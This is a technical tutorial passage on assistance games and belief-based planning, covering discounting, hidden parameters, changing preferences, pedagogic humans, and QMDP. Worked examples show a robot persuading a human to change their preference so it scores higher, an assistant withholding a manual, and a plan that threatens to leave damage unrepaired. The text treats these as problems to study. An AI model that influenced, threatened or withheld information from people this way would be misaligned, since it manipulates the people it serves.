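An assistance problem has two discount factors, which need not be equal. One is part of the human model and determines what the robot infers from the human's choices. The robot uses the other to compare its own plans.

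Suppose tea is ready now and coffee takes three steps, and the human values their favourite drink at 10 and the other at 6. A human who prefers coffee must choose between tea now, worth 6, and coffee later, worth 10γ³. With γ = 0.9, coffee is worth 7.29 and the human waits. With γ = 0.8, it is worth 5.12 and the human takes the tea. If the robot sees the human take the tea, and assumes that γ = 0.9 and that the human makes no mistakes, it becomes certain that the human prefers tea. If it assumes γ = 0.8 instead, it learns nothing about the preference, because the human would take the tea either way. A robot that assumes the wrong γ may be confidently wrong about which drink the human prefers, however well it plans afterwards.

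The human's γ can itself be part of θ. If all four combinations of preferred drink and discount factor are equally likely, seeing the human take the tea raises both the probability that they prefer tea and the probability that γ is 0.8 from 1/2 to 2/3. The robot has to keep a joint belief, because the observation rules out a patient coffee drinker. Multiplying separate beliefs about the drink and γ would still give that combination a probability of 1/9.

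It is harder to say which γ the robot should plan with. The robot should use the human's γ if impatience is part of what the human wants. But if the human would like help overcoming that impatience, the robot should use their γ to interpret their choices, not to make its own. Many experiments cited in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) also suggest that people's discounting may not fit any constant γ. Schultheis and colleagues show in simulations that one can estimate the shape of a discount function from observed decisions.

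### Hidden-parameter and Bayes-adaptive models

A hidden-parameter MDP is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions, in which an unobserved parameter determines the transitions. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) defines the parameter so that it also determines the rewards and stays fixed during an episode. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (2020) allows separate hidden parameters for the transitions and the reward. For planning, these models are POMDPs in which the hidden part of the state is constant, so the backup above applies directly.

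The Bayes-adaptive MDP is more general because its belief ranges over whole MDPs. In the standard case every transition probability is unknown, so 50 states and four actions give 200 distributions over next states, with 9,800 free numbers in total. If the transitions depend on a single human parameter, the robot may need to learn only one number, and what it learns in one state helps in all the others. Bayes-adaptive agents usually also see their rewards, as Ma and Lee's does.

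Human biases can be hidden parameters too. In De Peuter and Kaski's advice problem, the assistant knows how the world works, but its transitions are still uncertain because they depend on how a human with unknown biases responds to its advice. The human is modeled as first picking an action, then switching to the advised one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much better the advice looks to them. The human may judge Δ using a mistaken model of the problem, and the assistant also infers the parameters of that mistaken model. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, an assistant that inferred biases earned the human more reward than one that ignored them.

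A small problem shows why the assistant must not average over these parameters too early. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a user who can go left for a certain reward of 0.5, or right to a second choice, where left earns −1 and right earns +1. Without help, the user goes left, though they would pick at random if they reached the second choice. If the assistant recommends the best route, which is right twice, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability x, the expected reward is (1 − x)/2 + x². When x is between 0 and 0.5, this is less than the 0.5 the user would get without help.

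Now let x be 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely. Averaging x first gives 0.5, and the recommendation appears to be worth exactly what the user would get alone. The true average is over the values in the two cases, (0.86 + 0.46)/2 = 0.66. The belief backup finds this value because when the user goes right after the first suggestion, the probability that x = 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the user will probably accept the next suggestion too.

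Dieckow and Murena's algorithm keeps a belief about the user but doesn't carry out this backup. It samples possible users from the belief, finds the best policy for each, and picks a suggestion at random from those policies. In this problem, it would recommend going right first only half the time, for an average of 0.58. But in a grid world with simulated users who accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the algorithm did about as well as an assistant that knew the user's parameters. Assistants did worst when they greatly overestimated how often the user would accept.

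Some hidden features of the human change during the task. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user who acts sensibly on faulty memories, such as someone who looks for a phone in the room where they wrongly remember leaving it. The user's rate of forgetting is constant, but the contents of their memory change at every step, and the assistant has to infer both. In a simulated maze, it inferred the rate from fewer than 100 observations. An assistant that knows this rate can remind someone who forgets a little, and tell someone who forgets a lot what to do.

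### When θ changes over time

Tastes and goals can change as well. The robot then needs a model of the change, D(θ′ | θ), and its belief update has two steps. It first predicts where θ has moved, and then applies Bayes' rule to the next human action:

b⁻(θ′) = Σ_θ D(θ′ | θ) b(θ)

b′(θ′) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ′) b⁻(θ′)

If no evidence will arrive and the robot can't influence the change, averaging the reward still works, but with a different mean reward at each step.

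Suppose the drinks robot's human switches between tea and coffee with probability 0.1 at each step. Starting from p = 0.5, the answer "tea" raises the belief to 0.8, but by the time the robot can act, the belief has fallen to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Bringing tea is then worth 4.8 instead of 6, and asking first is worth 3.32 instead of 4.4. However often the human says "tea", the belief when the robot acts can't exceed about 0.87. Answers also go out of date, so ten steps after a single "tea", the belief is back down to 0.53 and the robot has reason to ask again.

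A robot that wrongly assumes a person's taste is fixed is slow to notice a change. After hearing "tea" five times and then "coffee" twice, it still gives tea a probability of 0.985, while a robot that allows for drift gives tea only 0.27. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test for this kind of failure in conversational assistants. The test's designers write preference changes into simulated users' histories in advance, vary how openly the users reveal them, and make sure the topic comes up in at least three later sessions. Because they know when each change happens, they can tell when an assistant's well-supported belief becomes wrong. About a tenth of the users never change, so the test can also check whether an assistant sees changes that aren't there.

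The human's goal often changes at recognisable moments, such as when they finish a subtask. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) studies a human and an AI agent who share a list of subtasks. While the human heads for a subtask, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which one it is. When the human finishes it, the agent predicts the next one by simulating the human's behaviour from that point, then mixes the prediction with a uniform distribution in case the human chooses less sensibly than the simulation assumes. The paper proves that the agent can plan optimally using only the positions, the list of finished subtasks and its belief.

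In this model, the agent can influence the human's next goal by finishing a subtask itself, which removes that subtask from the human's options. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues rule out such influence by fixing the sequence of preferences before play begins. They prove that learning to assist well has fundamental limits if preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

If the robot can influence θ, the backup may also give the wrong action the highest value. Even a robot with a correct model can gain by changing θ, though it can't gain by steering its belief about a fixed θ. Suppose the drinks robot can spend one step, with a reward of −1, persuading the human to want tea. It can then bring tea, for a total of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Asking is worth only 4.4, so the robot persuades the human. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem using a dynamic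 reward MDP, in which the human's earlier and later reward functions can score the same event differently. It shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence of this kind.

Scoring the drink by the taste the human had at the start would remove the incentive to persuade them. At p = 0.5, persuading the human and bringing tea would then be worth −1, and the robot would ask. But under the same rule, the robot would also bring tea to someone who had since come to prefer coffee unprompted. The robot can use Bayes' rule to compute how likely each change is, but the designer has to decide which of the human's reward functions should count.

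## When the human plans around what the robot will infer

Every backup so far used a model of the human that didn't depend on the robot's later plans. But people who know a robot is learning from them may choose an action partly for what the robot will infer from it, and how much they gain from this depends on the robot's plan. The likelihoods in Bayes' rule then depend on the values that the backup has to compute.

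The office-supplies game is a simple case. Suppose the human makes whatever is worth most on their own turn, which is two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. The robot's best response is to make 90 of the same item. A human with θ = 0.49 then gets 1.02 from their two staples and 45.9 from the robot's 90. If the human made one of each instead, those would be worth 1, but the robot would conclude that θ is 1/2 and make 50 of each, which is worth 50. The human would lose 0.02 on their own turn and gain 4.1 on the robot's.

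Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the human should do this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. They use the example to prove that acting like an expert who ignores the robot isn't always the best response to a robot that expects that behavior. With a uniform prior, the change raises the average total reward from 69.00 to 69.27. If the robot knew θ, the average would be 69.28.

They also tested this in a simulated grid world, where a human steers a robot for a while before it acts alone. An expert demonstration goes straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. In their example, an instructive demonstration visits both areas of high reward. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after instructive demonstrations, even though it assumed both kinds came from a slightly noisy expert.

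A human who considers what the robot will infer is called pedagogic. A literal robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, while a pragmatic robot takes into account that the human may be teaching it.

### The coordinator

As an example of planning for a pedagogic human, suppose the drinks robot can't ask questions, but the human sets out a cup before the robot chooses a drink. Coffee drinkers lose 2 if they set out the teacup, which is too small for them. Tea drinkers lose nothing with either the teacup or the mug. The right drink is still worth 10 and the wrong one −10, and it all happens in one step, so there is no discounting.

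Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remove the circularity by reducing the game to an ordinary POMDP. The decision-maker in this POMDP is an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the prescribed action. When the coordinator sees that action, it rules out every θ for which the rule prescribed something else. The rule therefore serves as the human model, and the coordinator chooses it as part of the plan.

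The difficulty is that |A_H| human actions and |Θ| possible parameters give |A_H|^|Θ| rules, so the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| joint actions to consider at each step. In a two-ingredient version of the kitchen game of Malik and colleagues, each player has three actions, one for each ingredient and one for doing nothing. With two recipes, the coordinator has 9 × 3 = 27 joint actions. With six, it has 729 × 3 = 2,187.

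### Choosing the human's action separately for each θ

Malik and colleagues found that the planner doesn't have to search through these rules. A conditional plan σ already specifies what the robot will do after each human action, and its α-vectors give the value of every continuation for each θ. The human knows θ, so these are exactly the numbers the human needs to compare actions. If σ begins with the robot action a_R, the value of a_H to a human with parameter θ is

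Q_H(s, a_H, σ; θ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) α_{σ(a_H, s′)}(s′, θ)

and the modified backup lets the human take the best action:

α_σ(s, θ) = max_{a_H} Q_H(s, a_H, σ; θ)

The earlier formula for α had a fixed average over human actions where this one has a maximum. (Malik and colleagues write the backup for rewards that depend only on the state and θ, which makes no difference to the argument.)

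The maximum gives the same result as a search through all the rules. For a fixed robot plan, the average value of a rule δ is Σ_θ b(θ) Q_H(s, δ(θ), σ; θ). Each term in this sum depends on the rule's instruction for only one θ, so the planner can choose the best instruction for each θ separately. With three actions and six recipes, it compares 18 values instead of 729 rules. The best instructions also don't depend on the belief b, so a plan's α-vector is still a fixed list of numbers and the plan's value is still linear in b.

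In the cup example, a robot plan is a choice of drink for each cup:

| Robot's plan | Tea drinker's best cup | Coffee drinker's best cup | Value (tea, coffee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea for a teacup, coffee for a mug | Teacup | Mug | (10, 10) |
| Coffee for a teacup, tea for a mug | Mug | Teacup | (10, 8) |
| Always tea | Either | Mug | (10, −10) |
| Always coffee | Either | Mug | (−10, 10) |

No other plan beats the first at any belief, so the planner needs to keep only that one. A mug comes to mean coffee because it is the coffee drinker's best reply to the plan, so the planner never had to assume that meaning.

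Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this backup finds an optimal pair, and that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. They timed it against standard exact value iteration on the kitchen game with two ingredients:

| Number of recipes | Standard backup | Modified backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
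| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified method took five seconds. Sampling and point-based planners can use the modified method's backup on larger games.

The optimal pairs include some behaviour that would be wasteful for a person working alone. In the sandwich-or-soup game, the robot begins by preparing meat. A human who ignores the robot's inferences may then add bread for either dish, which leaves the robot unsure which to make. In the optimal pair, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. The robot can infer from the pause that the human wants a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. Across the games tested, the optimal pair always made the right dish,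 while a literal robot paired with a human who ignored its inferences failed up to half the time.

The modified backup makes the human's best reply easy to find, but choosing the robot's plan can still be hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the same simplification for single-step games, searching only over robot policies and letting the human reply optimally for each θ. They prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best average reward, even when the human's action is purely a signal. With k signals, the robot can use at most k different responses, and each response satisfies some set of possible humans. Choosing the k responses that together satisfy the most humans is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

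### A fixed point between values and beliefs

Real people don't always take the best action. Malik and colleagues therefore allow any human whose action probabilities depend only on the values Q_H. For a Boltzmann-rational human, the maximum becomes a weighted average:

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H) Q_H(s, a_H, σ; θ), with π_H(a_H) proportional to exp(β Q_H(s, a_H, σ; θ))

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had earlier treated the same kind of human by working with beliefs instead of conditional plans. They assume that the human sees the robot's action before choosing their own, and that the human can work out the robot's current belief b. Two equations then have to hold together:

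π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) b(θ)

The robot chooses its next action using b′, so Q depends on b′, and b′ depends on π_H, which depends on Q. A solution is a fixed point, where the values produce the human behaviour the robot assumed when it updated its belief. The planner starts at the last step, where the robot's later beliefs no longer matter, and works backwards, solving for a fixed point at each step.

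In the cup example, suppose β = 0.1 and the robot initially thinks the human wants coffee with probability 0.2. In one candidate solution, the robot brings coffee for a mug and tea for a teacup. The right cup is then worth 20 more than the wrong one to a tea drinker and 22 more to a coffee drinker, so tea drinkers take the mug with probability 0.12 and coffee drinkers with probability 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the human wants coffee is 0.65 after a mug and 0.03 after a teacup. The robot's best responses are therefore coffee for a mug and tea for a teacup, as assumed, so this is a fixed point.

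Fisac and colleagues tested their method in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread, where only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the human wants soup but the robot starts out believing they want salad. At the second turn the human waits. A pragmatic robot concludes that the human wants soup, because a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't correct its mistake, so only the pragmatic robot makes the soup.

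With four recipes and a uniform prior, the probabilities of cooking the right one were as follows:

| Human | Literal robot, human who ignores its inferences | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Always takes the best action | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Teaching makes little difference when the human's choices are almost random. At β = 2.5, a pedagogic human who often makes mistakes does about as well as one who makes none but doesn't teach. The simulated humans behave exactly as the robot's model assumes. Real people may not, so the table shows the benefit of teaching only when people teach as the robot expects.

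### When a better option lowers the average

Unlike the maximum, the Boltzmann average can fall when an action improves. Suppose β = 1 and the human chooses between actions worth 5 and 0. The average value is 4.97. If the worse action improves from 0 to 1, the average falls to 4.93, because the human now chooses it more often. In general, a small improvement to an action lowers the average when the action's value is more than 1/β below the average.

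Malik and colleagues don't discuss what this does to their algorithm. The argument that follows uses only their definitions.

When the human plans around what the robot will infer, pruning can discard the best plan. Suppose the human can press the right button, which is worth 5, or the wrong one. After the wrong one, the robot can do nothing, for a value of 0, or repair some of the damage, for a value of 1. Doing nothing is worse for every θ, so pruning discards it, and every plan that remains includes the repair and is worth 4.93. But a plan to do nothing after the wrong button would have been worth 4.97, because it makes the human more careful.

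This can't happen with a rational human. Suppose we replace a discarded continuation with another that is at least as good at the belief the robot would then hold. If every possible human kept to their old action, the average value would not fall, and letting each of them choose again cannot lower it. The published optimality proof assumes the human takes the best action, so it covers the rational case but not the Boltzmann one. The problem also doesn't arise with a human who takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random, because the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on its consequences.

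It is debatable whether the robot should use the discarded plan, which threatens to leave the damage unrepaired if the human presses the wrong button. Once the human has pressed it, repairing the damage is better, so the robot gains from the threat only if it commits in advance and the human believes it. Fisac and colleagues' robot chooses again at each new belief, so it would make the repair. Most designers would probably prefer that, and they would lose little. With two human actions, the Boltzmann average is never more than 0.28/β below the maximum, which limits what any such threat can gain in one step.

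*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes a related effect, in which the assistant withholds information. A human chooses between two options for a computer command. The better option is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which option is better. At β = 1, a human who reads the manual earns an average of 6.99 when the better option is worth 7 but only 0.73 when it is worth 1, for an overall average of 3.86. A human who reads the summary expects the better option to be worth 4, so they choose more carefully when it is worth only 1, and they average 3.93 overall. The optimal assistant therefore hides the manual. People do take more care when more is at stake, but I wouldn't trust the exact Boltzmann formula enough to let a robot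 withhold help or information because of it.

The second problem is that repeated backups may not converge. The earlier proof that a backup shrinks the gap between two value functions by a factor of γ required both calculations to use the same human model, but here the human model changes with the values. A rational human still causes no problem, because taking a maximum never widens a gap, but a Boltzmann average can. At β = 1, values of 2.4 and 0 have an average of 2.20. If both values move by 0.1, to 2.5 and −0.1, the average moves by 0.12. Multiplying by γ = 0.9 gives 0.108, which is larger than the original gap of 0.1. With two human actions, the average can widen a gap by a factor of at most about 1.2, whatever β is. For a fixed robot policy, repeated backups must therefore converge if γ is below about 0.83, but this argument doesn't establish convergence for higher γ. With more actions,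 the factor can be larger.

This leaves a gap in another of Malik and colleagues' proofs, which bounds the error of an approximate version of their method. The proof treats each backup as belonging to an ordinary POMDP, where the human's action probabilities are fixed and the backup shrinks errors. It doesn't account for errors in the values that also change the predicted human behaviour. For a rational human, the exact backup still shrinks errors because the coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP, but the bound needs a different proof for a Boltzmann human.

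*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives an example of an ordinary MDP, with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98, in which value iteration with a Boltzmann average has two fixed points for a range of β. The values it converges to can therefore depend on where it starts. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (Song, Parr and Carin, 2018) proves that the values still stay within a fixed distance of the optimum, even if they never converge. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and no value above 10, this distance is 0.75 for β = 10 and 0.09 for β = 100.

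One can restore convergence, but only by changing the human model. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves that the values converge to the optimum if β grows without limit from one sweep to the next. The result then describes a human who makes no mistakes. Asadi and Littman propose replacing the Boltzmann average with

(1/ω) log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(ω x_i) )

where x₁ to x_n are the values of the actions and ω plays a role like that of β. This expression never falls when an action improves, and it never widens a gap. But it isn't the average reward of a human with a fixed β. To make the two agree, Asadi and Littman let β vary from state to state, and a designer would have to check whether real people's mistakes vary in the same way. With a finite horizon, none of this is necessary, because working backwards from the last step gives every plan a definite value.

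### The ceiling on a literal robot's belief

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a literal robot can be impossible to correct, even when the human makes no mistakes, so building one to avoid these complications may not be safer.

In the cup example, a coffee drinker who ignores the robot's inferences always takes the mug, and a tea drinker takes either cup with probability 1/2. If a literal robot begins with probability b that the human wants coffee and then sees a mug, its new probability is

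b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

This is the highest probability of coffee that any cup can produce. If b is below 1/3, that probability is below 1/2, so the robot still brings tea. The teacup would only make the robot more confident that the person wants tea. A coffee drinker therefore gets tea whichever cup they take. At b = 0.2, the robot's average reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, while the plan in the first row of the table would earn 10.

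In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, two building blocks already stand in a stack, and the human and the robot each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. If the human places a block on top, the literal robot assigns probability 1 to the second shape and completes it. If the human places a block at the side, a literal robot that initially gave the first shape a probability below 1/3 still assigns the second a higher probability and puts its own block on top, so with this robot either choice produces the second shape.

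More generally, suppose k actions are optimal for the true goal, m are optimal for an alternative, and the k are all among the m. After the robot sees one of the k actions, its probability for the true goal rises to at most

m b / (m b + k(1 − b))

Assuming the human is more rational doesn't help, since this is already the limit as β grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar in their grid world, where the robot lost the least reward when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it assumes the human behaves randomly, and if it assumes perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish the many reward functions with the same best path.

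The ceiling applies to a single observation. If the same human set out a mug every morning, each mug would double the odds of coffee, and a literal robot that began at b = 0.2 would switch to coffee after the third. If it began at b = 0.01, it would need seven mugs. The ceiling does the most harm when the robot has to act at once or can't undo its action.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

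A pragmatic robot can break the ceiling, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which it doesn't need to solve the full fixed-point problem. Their robot simulates a short chain of players:

1. A human chooses the best actions for θ as if alone.
2. A literal robot interprets these actions by Bayes' rule and responds, with some random mistakes.
3. A pedagogic human chooses the actions that lead to the best results with that literal robot.
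4. The real robot interprets what it sees as the pedagogic human's behaviour and responds as well as it can.

When these players compare actions in steps 2 to 4, they assume that the robot will know θ from the next step onwards. This is usually too optimistic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the result is an optimal pair for the whole game if two conditions hold:

- No action is optimal for the pedagogic human under more than one θ, so any action they take identifies θ.
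- Signalling is free. After any of these actions, a robot that knew θ could still reach the full oracle value.

The first condition means that the robot has identified θ after one action, so the optimistic assumption is correct. The second means that the pair earns the oracle value for every θ, which is the most any pair can earn. Once the oracle values are available, checking both conditions takes time proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|. The cup example meets both conditions because the pedagogic tea drinker takes the teacup, the coffee drinker takes the mug, and both get 10.

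The simulated literal robot has to make mistakes for this to work. At b = 0.2, a literal robot that always chose the better drink would bring tea for either cup, so a tea drinker would have no reason to prefer the teacup and a mug would still be ambiguous. If the literal robot sometimes brings the wrong drink, it does so more often after a mug, because it is less sure that the human wants tea, and this gives a tea drinker a reason to take the teacup. A perfectly rational pedagogic human will take the teacup however small that advantage is.

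When the human makes mistakes, the result depends heavily on the amount of noise. If the pedagogic human and the simulated robot both have β = 1, the simulated robot brings coffee after a mug only 0.13% of the time, so the teacup is worth just 0.025 more to a tea drinker. The real robot's probability of coffee after a mug is then 0.31, no better than a literal robot's. If the simulated robot instead has β = 0.1, the teacup is worth 4.4 more, and the probability rises to 0.95. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the general pattern in their block example, where the human's β has to grow exponentially with the simulated robot's for the signal to stay clear when b is below 1/3.

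Many assistance games don't meet the conditions. With three possible drinks and two cups, the human has to choose the same cup for at least two of the drinks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work such cases, where one action narrows down θ without identifying it. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has far more possible goals than actions, so no single action could identify θ.

The second condition fails if tea drinkers lose 1 by using the teacup. At b = 0.2, the chain of simulated players with a robot β of 0.1 still ends with tea drinkers taking the teacup and coffee drinkers taking the mug, for an average of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2. If they swapped cups, the average would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. Each coffee drinker would lose 2, more than the 1 each tea drinker loses now, but there are fewer coffee drinkers. One round of reasoning starts from what each human would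 do alone, so it can miss an arrangement in which the rarer kind of human does the signalling.

### More than one convention

In the original cup example, where tea drinkers don't care which cup they use, the robot and the human could also agree that a teacup means coffee and a mug means tea. Tea drinkers would take the mug, coffee drinkers would take the teacup and lose 2, and the robot would always bring the right drink. Neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, although it is worse than the obvious convention.

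A literal robot and a human who ignores its inferences can also be in equilibrium. At b = 0.2, the robot is right to bring tea for either cup, given how the human behaves, and the human can't gain by behaving differently while the robot always brings tea. Neither player can therefore get past the inference ceiling by changing strategy alone.

| What the human and robot do | Average reward at b = 0.2 |
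|---|---|
| Both take a teacup to mean tea | 10 |
| Both take a teacup to mean coffee | 9.6 |
| The robot always brings tea | 6 |
| The human uses the first convention, the robot the second | −10 |

The last row isn't an equilibrium, but it can happen if each player computes a sensible solution separately. The robot then brings the wrong drink every time, which is much worse than ignoring the cups.

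The modified backup avoids the worse equilibria because it compares all the robot's plans and keeps the best. But the human still isn't told which plan the robot has chosen, and the backup doesn't settle ties. Fisac and colleagues give an example in which the human can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours is the natural convention, but swapping them earns the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how a real human and robot would coordinate on an optimal pair of policies.

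One possibility is to rely on what people find obvious. Fisac and colleagues cite focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for solutions that people converge on without discussion, such as meeting at noon. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method, the focal point is how a person would act if alone. Coffee drinkers would take a mug even if no robot were watching, so taking a mug comes to mean wanting coffee. But this doesn't help with the buttons, because a person alone has no reason to press either.

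The players can also learn a convention by repeated play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that earlier work on how signals acquire meaning does not guarantee that learners will reach the best equilibrium. They design a learning algorithm for each player and prove that together the algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. The human's algorithm finds a good pair of policies and rarely changes it. The assistant, which sees its rewards, learns by trial and error how to respond to each human action, and adapts when the human's policy changes. Over T rounds, the average shortfall from this benchmark shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), or roughly as T^(−1/2) if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce each new policy.

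The assistant's half of this scheme is realistic because it needs only its own actions, the human's actions and the rewards as inputs, but the human's half requires people to follow an algorithm. Someone who often changes their habits, or who adapts to the assistant while it adapts to them, may end up with a worse convention or none.

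## Approximate methods for large problems

The exact backup could solve the drinks problem because θ had only two possible values. Each extra value adds a dimension to the belief, so the number of beliefs to consider grows quickly. If a robot stores probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs for two values of θ, 66 for three, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard even with a finite horizon. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as all of these, and nobody knows how to solve one in polynomial time. It doesn't help much that θ never changes. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization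 for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites a proof by Fern and Tadepalli that the problem is still PSPACE-complete for an assistant that only suggests actions, which the user accepts or rejects. The same work shows that a simple greedy assistant loses only a bounded amount of reward, so a good approximation may be easy to find even when the best plan is not.

### Averaging the oracle action values

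The cheapest approximation that still uses the belief is QMDP, also called hindsight optimisation. It starts by solving one ordinary MDP for each θ. This gives Q_θ(s, a_R), the value of taking action a_R now and acting optimally afterwards with θ known. The robot then averages these values and takes the action with the highest average:

Q_QMDP(s, b, a_R) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a_R)

After the human acts, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule and repeats the calculation. Because it does not plan over beliefs, the computation grows only linearly with the number of possible values of θ.

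The formula averages over θ for the current action but uses the oracle value from the next step onwards, so it would be exact if the robot were always about to learn θ. Otherwise, it overestimates the value of any action that postpones a decision.

Suppose the drinks robot can also wait, with no penalty, while the human says nothing. At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values are as follows:

| Action | QMDP's value | True value if the robot acts optimally afterwards |
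|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96 |
| Ask | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 4.4 |
| Bring either drink | 0 | 0 |

Waiting leaves the robot's belief at 0.5, so it waits forever and earns 0 instead of 4.4. The same happens at any p between 0.05 and 0.95. QMDP always values asking one point below waiting, because it computes both values as if the robot will learn θ either way, so the answer adds no value.

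A robot that plans on a frozen belief doesn't ask either, but for the opposite reason: it expects to learn nothing from the answer.

Without the option to wait, QMDP does much better. Asking is then the only way to put off the decision, so the robot asks until p is above 0.9 or below 0.1, which happens when one drink has two more answers in its favor than the other. Starting from p = 0.5, this plan is worth about 4.0, only 0.4 less than the best plan, because the robot asks a little too often.

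### When the human keeps giving evidence

QMDP is a reasonable choice if evidence arrives whatever the robot does. If the silent human instead named the right drink with probability q at each step, waiting would be worth more than 4.4 once q exceeded about 0.09. QMDP's optimistic assumption is correct in the extreme case of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's games, where one human action identifies θ.

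Javdani and colleagues use QMDP for shared autonomy, in which a person and an automatic system control a robot together. In one of their tasks, the user steers a robot arm with a joystick to pick up a bite of food, and θ is the bite they want. The user moves the joystick throughout, so the system gets evidence about θ without requesting it. Planning to gather evidence could even annoy the user, because the system might move the arm to where the user's next input would best distinguish the bites, instead of towards the food.

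The usual alternative is to predict the user's goal and start helping only once confidence in the prediction passes a threshold. In the feeding task, such a system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the threshold and helped for only 31% of the time. QMDP can help much earlier because some actions are good for several goals. If all the bites are in front of the arm, moving forward and turning the fork the right way help with all of them. But when the arm is directly between two equally likely bites, no movement helps with both, so QMDP helps little until the user indicates a direction.

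Users finished both the feeding task and a simpler grasping task faster and with less joystick input when using QMDP than when using a predict-then-act system. They preferred QMDP for feeding but had no clear preference for grasping. In a gift-wrapping task, where the person and the robot worked separately on the same set of boxes, QMDP reduced idle time and collisions. Results for total time were mixed, partly because the predict-then-act robot could use a faster motion planner once it had settled on a goal.

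A joystick has to feel responsive, so Javdani and colleagues chose a cost function simple enough to give each goal's value as a formula, which let the system update its action 50 times a second. They also calculated these values as though the user would stop steering and the robot would finish alone, so the values don't depend on the human model. The system still needs that model to interpret the joystick input.

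If a robot arm moves towards a bite of food because the system thinks the user wants it, the movement is not evidence that the user does. Treating it as evidence would make the system more and more confident in its own guess. Javdani and colleagues therefore use only the user's inputs to update the system's belief about what the user wants.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar mistake. An assistant that hasn't moved yet might take its own inaction as a sign that the human's goal needs no help. The paper's assistant also updates only on what the human does and says. People give it ambiguous instructions, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan for the human and itself, and a language model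 estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to give the instruction. The assistant combines these likelihoods with those of the human's movements using Bayes' rule, then uses QMDP to choose how to help.

In 30 gridworld problems with keys, doors and four gems, the assistant gave the human's true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the human's instruction and movements. The average was 0.55 with only the instruction and 0.31 with only the movements, and the resulting plans were 26% and 68% longer, respectively. These comparisons mainly test how well the assistant infers the goal, because all three versions choose their actions in the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in many settings an assistant should ask questions, which would require planning over beliefs.

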